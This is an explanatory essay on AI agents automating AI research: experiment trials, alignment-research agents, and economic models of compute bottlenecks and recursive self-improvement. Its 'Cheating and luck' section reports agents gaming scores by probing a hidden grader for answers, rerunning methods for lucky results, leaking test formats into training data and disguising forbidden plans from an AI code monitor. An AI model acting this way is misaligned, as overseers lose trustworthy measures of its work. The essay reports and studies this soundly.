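The best-known trial of Karpathy's *autoresearch*, which uses five-minute training runs, took place in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that improved training. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger but still fairly small model, which trained about 11 percent faster. According to VentureBeat figures relayed by Verdent, a software vendor, this speedup cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

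The agent's speed was limited mainly by how long each experiment took to run. Running 700 five-minute experiments in a row would take 58 hours, so some must have been shorter or overlapped, unless "two days" is a loose figure. No person did the same task for comparison. A researcher who needed ten minutes between runs would take 175 working hours to complete 700 experiments, which is more than four ordinary weeks. But she would probably need fewer, since only one in 35 of the agent's experiments helped.

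Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried the same system overnight on a model trained on company data. He reported that it ran 37 experiments and improved performance by 19 percent. This trial also had no comparison with human researchers.

Some critics said Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the older practice of using a program to search for good settings and network designs. He replied that the older architecture searches were "totally useless by comparison", because his agent could write any code, look things up online and learn from earlier experiments. This is a real difference, but a fair test would give both methods the same 700 runs, and Kahn mentions no such test.

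Karpathy expects every leading AI company to adopt the approach, with groups of agents tuning small models and passing the best ideas up to larger ones. He acknowledges that this is much more complex at scale. His agent worked on 630 lines of code, and the code that trains a frontier model is orders of magnitude longer.

### Ten thousand runs in a public contest

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In one version, contestants may change only the optimiser and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed loss. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a trial in which two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, worked on this version for two weeks. They completed about 10,000 runs, using about 14,000 chip-hours on Nvidia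 H200s.

Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, 2 percent fewer than the 2,990 of the best human entry. The human record had been falling during the trial, and the agents' best entries relied heavily on optimisers that other contestants had just published. For one stage, Prime Intellect required every idea to pass a novelty check, and neither agent improved on the baseline in that stage.

Waiting for people was a problem even here. Claude kept stopping for directions, although its instructions were to carry on, and it spent about 22 hours of the first session idle as a result. At one point it reported that it had no options left and waited two and a half hours, until someone told it to keep going. Codex rarely stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what the agents were doing.

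The agents also made poor choices. They sometimes gave up on a new optimiser after trying it without adjusting the learning rate. Codex ended some runs before the learning rate had come down, so it may have rejected good ideas. Codex also took about 74 hours to get from one optimiser to a nearly identical one. Claude found one of its most useful ideas only because a restart made it check the contest's latest entries.

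Prime Intellect describes the trial as rough and thinks agents can already do better. In another test, however, Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered only 9.3 percent of the progress people had made on a months-long task, according to Backlist's short notice *NanoGPT-Bench*. The agents mostly tuned settings.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave a team of agents an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. The score is

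performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (score with correct labels − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, and the student would reach 80 percent if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the student to 75 percent has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents using Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000 in computing and model fees. The margin is impressive even though the comparison favours the agents. They worked for 800 hours in total, compared with 112 for two people working eight hours a day for a week. The agents could also invent methods, while the human result came from tuning existing ones.

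The models had only half a billion and four billion weights, and each training run took less than two hours. Run time probably limited how fast any single agent could progress, and the group progressed faster because nine agents worked in parallel. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours. This could work for independent experiments, but not for a long series in which each experiment depends on the one before.

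People chose the question, defined the score and gave each agent a different, deliberately vague direction to start from. The assigned directions mattered a lot. When the agents chose their own, they soon settled on a few, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and the team improved more slowly and ended with a lower score. But prescribing each step of the work was counterproductive. When the agents planned for themselves, they ran small tests of an idea before starting a full training run.

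The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, though a second method failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The model's score rose by half a point, which could have been noise. They suspect that they applied the method badly, and they tried only one simple way of getting the model's preferences. But VeLO also did well on small models and poorly on large ones, so this failure should be taken seriously.

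### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested a similar system on ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each behaviour, five agents using Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to retrain a small model to reduce it. Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The score combined three to five public tests, and a method did not count if it made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

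The best methods reduced all ten behaviours. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, compared with 20 percent for the human researchers.

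But the researchers submitted an idea and never saw a result, whereas the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and built on what worked. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison. It mostly measures the value of repeatedly testing ideas and learning from the results, which is still informative because an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers cost $150.

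The agents' own turns seem to have taken longer than the training. If five agents worked for the full 48 hours, they had 240 hours for about 150 methods, or 1.6 hours per method, of which training took half an hour. They spent the rest reading, writing a short paper about each method, getting the code approved and testing the trained model. Some searches ended early, so the average time per method may be lower.

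Starting an agent from a human researcher's idea made no difference to the results. Giving each of five agents a different human idea didn't help either, although assigned directions had helped in the earlier trial. Perhaps the newer agents needed less guidance because they began with a shared survey of the literature. In single runs on flattery, removing that survey lowered performance by almost nine points, and stopping the agents from reading each other's results lowered it by about six.

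The check for side effects was also fairly weak. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them. The methods still passed because the tests were too small to distinguish drops of that size from chance.

In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 looked for training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours and raised the model's alignment score to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. This trial is better evidence about large models than a test on a model with two billion weights. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after a model has worked on something for days, and each experiment on those failures would take much longer than 30 minutes.

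### Cheating and luck

An agent that works unattended towards a score may find ways to raise it without solving the problem. In the weak-to-strong trial, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was often correct, which let them ignore the teacher. On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which worked. An agent also extracted hidden answers from the scoring system by changing a single prediction, resubmitting everything and checking whether the score went up. If it did, the new prediction was right.

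None of the researchers had foreseen these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours. The cheating makes the 0.97 harder to interpret. However, the researchers had chosen the chat task because it was difficult to cheat on, and the winning method transferred to other tasks.

Chen and colleagues used an AI monitor to read every method's code before training. A later search of the agents' records still found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. In others, agents copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a winning method.

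A fast loop can select a useless method by luck, even if nobody cheats. If 150 methods all do nothing and their scores differ only by chance, the best will on average score about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 1.2 for the best of five. A laboratory that tries 30 times as many ideas therefore needs stricter tests, which take more chips and more time. Code approval also adds time to each cycle. Both reduce the speed-up in progress, but most of that reduction would not show up in a count of experiments per day.

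### Research papers without a score

Some research questions have no numerical score to improve. The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is designed to come up with an idea, test it and write a paper. Its developers described it in *Nature* in March 2026. Sakana submitted three papers the system had written to blind review at a workshop of a 2025 machine-learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand.

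One paper out of three passing review at a workshop is weak evidence of how often the system does good research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also points out that peer review is a noisy test. When the NeurIPS conference sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun. A developer can also generate many papers cheaply and announce only the successes.

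Kirgis and colleagues used a different method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good paper that was not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the findings. People who had written the paper, and had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's answer. The evaluation used two papers, one on controlling the personas that language models adopt and one on detecting when new data no longer resembles a model's training data.

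The agents, using Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate budget for chips. They searched the literature, repaired broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers with almost no help. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. But both reviewers rejected the results, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

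The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled those of the human researchers. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as a test failed. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It spent most of the remaining time writing a paper to argue that no solution of that kind existed, a conclusion one reviewer called "a huge leap".

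Both agents could ask AI reviewers for criticism. One reviewer, a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although each finished with more than half of its model budget unspent, so neither turn time nor run time limited them. A loop ten times as fast with the same judgement would presumably have reached the same dead ends sooner.

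Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. This agent used some real data, which was an improvement, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on switching between ideas. It had little left to test its best idea properly, and it also contributed nothing new.

The evidence comes from two questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the study's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. The agents also had to produce a paper and could not report that they had failed, which may have encouraged the negative results. Still, when two reviewers reject a paper this firmly, unfairness is probably not the only reason, and Kirgis and colleagues have published most of the material for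 others to check.

No significant cheating was found. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. They had been told what reviewers look for, but they could not raise the reviewers' opinion of their work by resubmitting it repeatedly.

### Why a score makes such a difference

An agent with mediocre judgement can do very well when runs are short and scored automatically, because each poor choice wastes little time, but it can do badly when runs are long. In Karpathy's trial, one experiment in 35 helped, or about three hours of five-minute runs for each improvement. At the same success rate, each improvement would take five weeks with day-long runs and more than eight years with 90-day runs.

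A score also lets the agent see when a method isn't improving, so it can drop that method and try another. On an open question, a failed test might mean that the idea is wrong or that the test was too small, and someone has to work out which. The agents in the shadow evaluations usually concluded that the idea was wrong.

There is some evidence that this kind of judgement is improving. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' work with Claude when the person had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, could see how the work had turned out. It preferred the best model's suggestion to the person's choice 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent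 of the time.

How much this weakness matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that major new ideas are years apart and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Agents are already good at much of that work. But Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gain they could explain to two discoveries. If that is right, agents could take over nearly all day-to-day experiments and still leave the most valuable part of research to people. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much work at the leading companies is open-ended, and nobody outside those companies is well placed to measure it.

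## How far chips limit the gain from more researchers

Agents with excellent judgement would still need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory replaced a thousand researchers with a million equally good agents overnight, its research labour would grow a thousandfold. Its experiment compute, the computing power available for research experiments, would stay the same, so each agent would have a thousandth of what each researcher had. The gain in speed would then depend on how far extra thinking can substitute for extra experiments.

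### Two inputs and a ceiling

Economists often model production with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution, which means that one input replaces another equally easily whatever the mix. Tom Davidson applies it to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025):

Y = [α × K^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, each as a multiple of its present level. The weight α, between 0 and 1, gives the importance of compute relative to labour. The substitution parameter ρ sets how easily compute and labour can replace each other.

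If ρ is 1, enough extra labour can replace any amount of compute. If ρ is 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1−α), so with equal weights the pace rises with the square root of labour and has no upper limit. If ρ is negative, the scarcer input limits how much the other can add.

With equal weights, a ρ of −0.2 and unchanged compute, ten times as much labour makes progress 2.8 times as fast, a thousand times as much makes it 10 times as fast, and a million times as much makes it 24 times as fast. As labour grows, L^−0.2 shrinks towards zero, so the pace approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32, which Davidson rounds to 30. Without more chips, no number of researchers could exceed this limit, however clever or fast-thinking they were. A factor of 32 is one and a half orders of magnitude, well short of Krueger's "many".

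The ceiling depends heavily on ρ. The table assumes equal weights and fixed compute. Its middle column uses 900 times today's labour, the amount five AI researchers were asked to imagine in interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025).

| ρ | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 3.7 | 4 |
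| −0.4 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.15 | 13 | 102 |
| −0.1 | 17 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 30 | no limit |

Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between under 2 and about 100. Epoch AI had earlier used a figure for American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, or a ceiling of about 6.

These estimates are a weak guide to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, while automating AI research would change it a thousandfold or more. They also measure the effect of having more workers, not of having workers who think faster or better.

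The ceiling also depends on α, the weight on compute, which Davidson sets to a half and treats as the less important parameter. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) guess that compute is 59 to 75 percent of AI companies' research spending, with salaries making up the rest. In a competitive market, that share should equal α. If α is two-thirds, the ceiling at a ρ of −0.2 drops from 32 to 7.6.

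Running the agents also takes chips. If a laboratory used a fifth of its experiment compute to run them, its ceiling would fall by a fifth, from 32 to about 26 with equal weights.

### What four companies bought

We can test the formula against past spending. A commenter on the forum version of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* pointed out that compute for AI experiments had grown by around eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, while research labour had grown by three or four. If ρ were −0.4, labour should have become the scarce input long ago, and companies should be spending a shrinking share of their money on chips as chips get cheaper, but that share doesn't seem to be shrinking.

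Davidson found this compelling, and it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. He thought it was weaker if K counts only near-frontier experiments, those close in size to the largest training runs. Companies have many more chips than a decade ago, but their largest runs have grown too, so they may not be able to run more near-frontier experiments than before.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried both versions on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as the prices of the two changed:

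compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

σ is the elasticity of substitution, equal to 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, and the formula has a ceiling only when they are complements. If wages double relative to the price of compute and a company responds by giving each employee six times as much compute, σ is about 2.6, so the company can evidently substitute one for the other easily.

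Whitfill and Wu took staff numbers from a business database, wages from financial statements and job listings, and compute prices from rental rates for graphics chips. This gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. With K as total research compute, they estimated the elasticity σ at 2.58, so compute and labour looked like strong substitutes. With K as the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

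The two versions disagree because compute became cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. In both, wages made up a falling share of research spending over the period. If the input that matters is compute, companies spent a growing share of their money on it even as its price fell, so they must have been replacing labour with it. If the input that matters is near-frontier experiments, its price rose faster than wages because the largest runs kept growing. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, so they probably could not use labour instead.

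The same pattern appeared when Whitfill and Wu used only DeepMind's data, left out 2024, or started in 2020. However, when they calculated compute prices differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. An elasticity below 1 no longer indicates strong substitutes, although they describe the result as qualitatively similar. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would limit the gain from more researchers to roughly 300-fold, a ceiling that would hardly matter at first.

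The weakest part of the data is research compute. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that ratio for every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, so in the second version experiments per employee vary only with staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu accept that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

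The first version has better data. But if total compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. So the study is good evidence that the definition of an experiment matters, but poor evidence for either value of σ.

### Nine hundred times the labour

In March 2024, Forethought interviewed five researchers who were current or former employees of leading AI companies. It asked them to imagine that 30 digital copies replaced each employee at their company. The copies would have the same skills as the employee but think 30 times as fast. They would run on additional chips, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate. The researchers then estimated how long a given amount of ordinary progress would take in this scenario.

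| Researcher | Estimate | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2 years; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 | 1.5, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years; 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year; 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, rising to between 5 and 10 |

Forethought summarises the range as 2 to 20 times. The formula gives about the same range for 900 times the labour, from 2 times when ρ is −1 to 17 times when ρ is −0.1. This agreement is limited evidence for the formula, because such a wide range of ρ would have fitted most answers the researchers were likely to give.

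Most of them said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Another expected diminishing returns once researchers had made the easy improvements. But one thought that a discovery on the scale of the Transformer was likely within three to ten years, and that abundant labour would greatly speed up the exploratory work leading to it.

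The estimates for single projects also differed widely. The first researcher thought a major project would go 50 percent faster. The third thought a project that had taken eight months would take three or four weeks, or possibly a few days.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and Forethought says their views probably represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. None of the five had seen anything like the situation they were asked about. The most useful part of their answers is the reasoning.

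### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) start by asking the opposite question, how much a company would lose with fewer, slower researchers. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of running one Nvidia H100 chip.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
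| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at today's median | Typical mix | All among the world's best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years | 10 million H100-years |

NormalCorp represents a future leading AI company, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after full automation, with 200,000 agents that each work 50 times as fast as a person. Each agent can therefore do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. This doesn't give the company time for a five-year training run, and Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore any advantage from longer runs.

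They guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp did in its week. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is similar to or larger than the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect it to speed up progress by a factor of at least roughly 10, and their best guess is about 20. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be badly handicapped but that AutomatedCorp would gain little has to explain why more labour would stop helping at just the level today's researchers provide.

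Greenblatt and Lifland allow for people getting in each other's way. SlowCorp has a fifth of NormalCorp's staff and AutomatedCorp has 50 times NormalCorp's staff, but they treat each difference as worth a factor of about three. They also assume that the agents' ideas are varied enough, which is generous because the agents may all be copies of one model.

The estimate assumes that losses and gains are symmetric, which is true in the formula only when ρ is 0. Leaving quality aside, a 50-fold change in speed and a threefold change in staff numbers change labour 150-fold. With equal weights and a ρ of 0, SlowCorp is 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is 12 times faster. If ρ is −0.2, SlowCorp is 22 times slower, but AutomatedCorp is only 7 times faster. A reader can therefore accept that SlowCorp would do very badly and still doubt that AutomatedCorp would gain as much as the estimate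 implies.

Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this objection and illustrate it with a wheat farm, which would produce far less wheat with a hundredth of its water but not much more with a hundred times as much. They answer that research compute has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, so the range of ratios of compute to researchers in which both are useful can't be narrow. They also imagine aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly. If these aliens followed the sceptic's argument, they would wrongly conclude that researchers as fast as us would be of no use to them.

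A commenter under *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* objected on more practical grounds that SlowCorp would have 625,000 chips per researcher but no methods suited to that ratio. An ordinary large training run would not finish within SlowCorp's week. A field that had always had so few people and so many chips would have developed faster training runs and automated much more of its tuning. Part of SlowCorp's handicap therefore comes from using methods developed for other companies, and AutomatedCorp gets no matching advantage. This makes "at least 10" look less secure, though the commenter still expected the adapted SlowCorp to be slower than today's companies.

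### Getting more from the same chips

Both the interviews and Davidson's analysis suggest ways for abundant labour to get more out of a fixed supply of chips. One is to choose experiments better. In Karpathy's trial, about one experiment in 35 helped. If an agent chose well enough that one in five helped, it would make the same progress with about a seventh of the compute.

The researchers who spoke to Forethought disagreed about how much experiments would speed up with better design. Two expected a gain of 15 percent or less, and two others expected a factor of two to four or five. One argued that good researchers already choose experiments well and that noise in the results limits how well anyone can choose. Another thought that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that abundant labour would help find more of them.

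Avoiding bugs is another way to save compute. Estimates of this gain ran from 5 percent to a factor of five, partly because the researchers meant different things by "bug". The word can mean a coding error, or a correctly run experiment that the team later realises addressed the wrong question. The largest runs would gain least, since companies usually remove most errors in smaller runs first.

A laboratory can also reduce the compute each experiment needs by using smaller models, stopping bad runs early, and applying its own discoveries. If its algorithms become twice as efficient, it can train twice as many models of a given ability on the same chips. Davidson considers this a serious problem for the bottleneck argument, which assumes that one essential input stays fixed. The efficiency gain helps only if experiments on models of that ability remain informative as the best models improve.

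Some improvements, such as better prompts, need few large experiments. One interviewee said that fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model for a particular purpose, is limited more by talent than by compute. Another suggestion was to have large groups of agents work on hard problems and then train the next model on their output.

Davidson argues that a company needs only one route to faster progress that chips do not limit, whereas the formula treats research as only as strong as its weakest link. He also cites the economist Chad Jones's hypothesis that ρ is low in the short run, because firms can't immediately make good use of extra workers, and rises towards zero once they have reorganised. Fast AI agents might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

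He concludes that ρ for AI research most likely lies between −0.2 and 0, mainly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He bases this judgement on conversations with researchers and a list of things that abundant labour could do. The first researcher in the interviews, who expected 30 years of progress to take ten years, might well disagree.

Davidson also says that values within this range give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But by the formula, 900 times the labour already multiplies the pace by 10 at one end of the range and by 30 at the other. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software becomes at least 100,000 times more efficient within a year without new hardware. This also depends on whether gains compound.

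### Discoveries that pay off only at scale

Those who think compute matters most argue that experiments that use less compute miss the most valuable discoveries. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson and his colleagues (2025) divide algorithmic advances into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. They reviewed the development of several families of language models, then tested some of the advances on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million weights.

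Three advances that help at every scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of about 3.5, while the Transformer's reported gains at large scale were a factor of 10 to 50. Josephson estimates that advances that depend on compute account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain. Multi-query attention, one of his examples, reduces the memory a model needs. It did almost nothing for training in the small test, and its developers had little use for it in 2019, but it became important once models were large enough to run short of memory.

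The experiments used one small model and measured only how well it predicted text, so the classification rests mostly on the literature. Researchers may also be able to discover an advance at small scale even if it helps most at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues measured a clear advantage for the Transformer even in small models, so a laboratory that could train only small models would very likely have noticed it.

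Davidson also replies that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell, but algorithmic progress did not slow. Josephson answers that the "small" experiments leading companies now run use dozens or hundreds of H100s and would have been enormous a few years ago. They may be large enough to show which ideas will work at full scale. If so, progress continued because experiments kept growing, and it might slow if they stopped growing.

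Some abilities may not appear in small models. One interviewee doubted that training on human feedback would have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it worked on GPT-3 and GPT-4. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* guessed, without inside knowledge or concrete figures, that companies usually test new training algorithms within two orders of magnitude of the compute they will finally use.

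Another participant in that discussion suggested that an automated company could instead develop its methods for training runs about a thousand times smaller than the largest it could run, and do many more experiments near that size. It would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress. If research at the smaller scale went 20 times as fast, the company could make that up in about three months, provided that the smaller models were capable enough to be worth improving.

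### Measuring the trade-off

Experiments could measure some of this directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small runs carry over to large ones, though only a few companies could afford such tests near the frontier.

The question was still open in autumn 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute to future research, while noting that it could be a strong complement to labour. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and want companies to report how they divide research spending between staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists much the same figures among the biggest unknowns. Even a few years of such data from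 one company would replace the fixed one-to-three ratio that Whitfill and Wu had to rely on.

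## Whether each gain speeds up the next

The comparisons of researchers and chips so far held a laboratory's labour fixed, for example at 900 times today's level. But automated researchers can improve the AI software they run on, which lets the laboratory run more of them, or cleverer ones, on the same chips. The next improvement can then come sooner, unless it is much harder to find.

A single jump in pace is different from a pace that keeps rising. If automation made progress ten times as fast and the pace then held steady, three years would bring 30 years of progress at the old rate. If the pace instead doubled at the end of each year, they would bring 70. People use "recursive self-improvement" for both. A METR note (2026) lists some people who apply the term to any feedback from AI models to AI progress, and others who reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than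 exponential.

The jump in labour could be very large. Chan and colleagues calculate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. Models wrote about 500,000 tokens in research trials lasting up to eight hours, so the chips could do the daily work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, and assumes that expert-level AI needs no more computing power than today's AI. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

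### Agents that write papers

Eth and Davidson use a toy model to show how the pace could keep changing after the jump. In it, one agent writes one paper a month, and two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two agents, which write two papers a month. The next doubling needs more papers than the first, because the easy ideas have already been used.

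| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Papers needed if the number triples | 2 | 6 | 18 |
| Months taken | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Papers needed if the number rises by half | 2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Months taken | 2 | 1.5 | 1.125 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If it rises by half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last, and the whole infinite series takes eight months. If it exactly doubled, every doubling would take two months.

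### The feedback equation

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University traces several recent models of this feedback to an equation that Chad Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, L is research labour, and δ sets the scale. The duplication parameter, λ, allows for researchers repeating each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The harder-to-find parameter, β, allows for the easy ideas running out. If β is 1 and the workforce stays the same size, software improves by the same amount every year, so each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

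After full automation, labour is no longer a separate quantity. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many agents:

L = C × A

Here C is the compute that runs the agents, which the model holds constant. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

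The growth rate rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, and falls if λ is smaller. Chan and colleagues express this as a ratio, the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

Progress accelerates if r is above 1, fades if r is below 1, and stays exponential if r is exactly 1. In the toy model, where agents never duplicate work, λ is 1. The number of papers per doubling grows by a factor of 2^β, so r is 0.63 in the slowing case and 1.71 in the accelerating one.

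Ord uses the letter r for something else, the whole exponent on A. Calling that exponent p,

p = 1 + λ − β

so p is above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β, which is also when r is above 1. The two thresholds coincide, but the values usually don't. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, r is 2 and p is 1.3.

Ord points out that this is a model of an explosion in labour, because the agents become more numerous but never more intelligent. He thinks of it as a lower bound, since a laboratory could also make its agents cleverer. Chan and colleagues extend the equation to cleverer agents by assuming that doubling training efficiency is worth as much as doubling the workforce. They call this assumption questionable, and it matters because the existing estimates of r use training efficiency. There is some support for treating efficiency in training a model like efficiency in running one. Eth and Davidson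 report that in image recognition, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

### What history suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated, because the same ratio applies to human research. The ratio is roughly the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research effort so far. In one crude estimate, Eth and Davidson put r at about 4 for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year.

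More careful analyses by Epoch AI gave lower figures for most fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimisation problem), 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then adjust for post-training and for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. They think each adjustment could as much as double r. Their best guess is 1 to 4, with high uncertainty. The two adjustments are mostly judgement, so the lower part of that range is better supported.

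Chan and colleagues rely on newer estimates from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. The central values for three subfields of AI range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90 percent intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. All three central values are above 1, but only one interval lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data behind the debate are shakier than most people realise.

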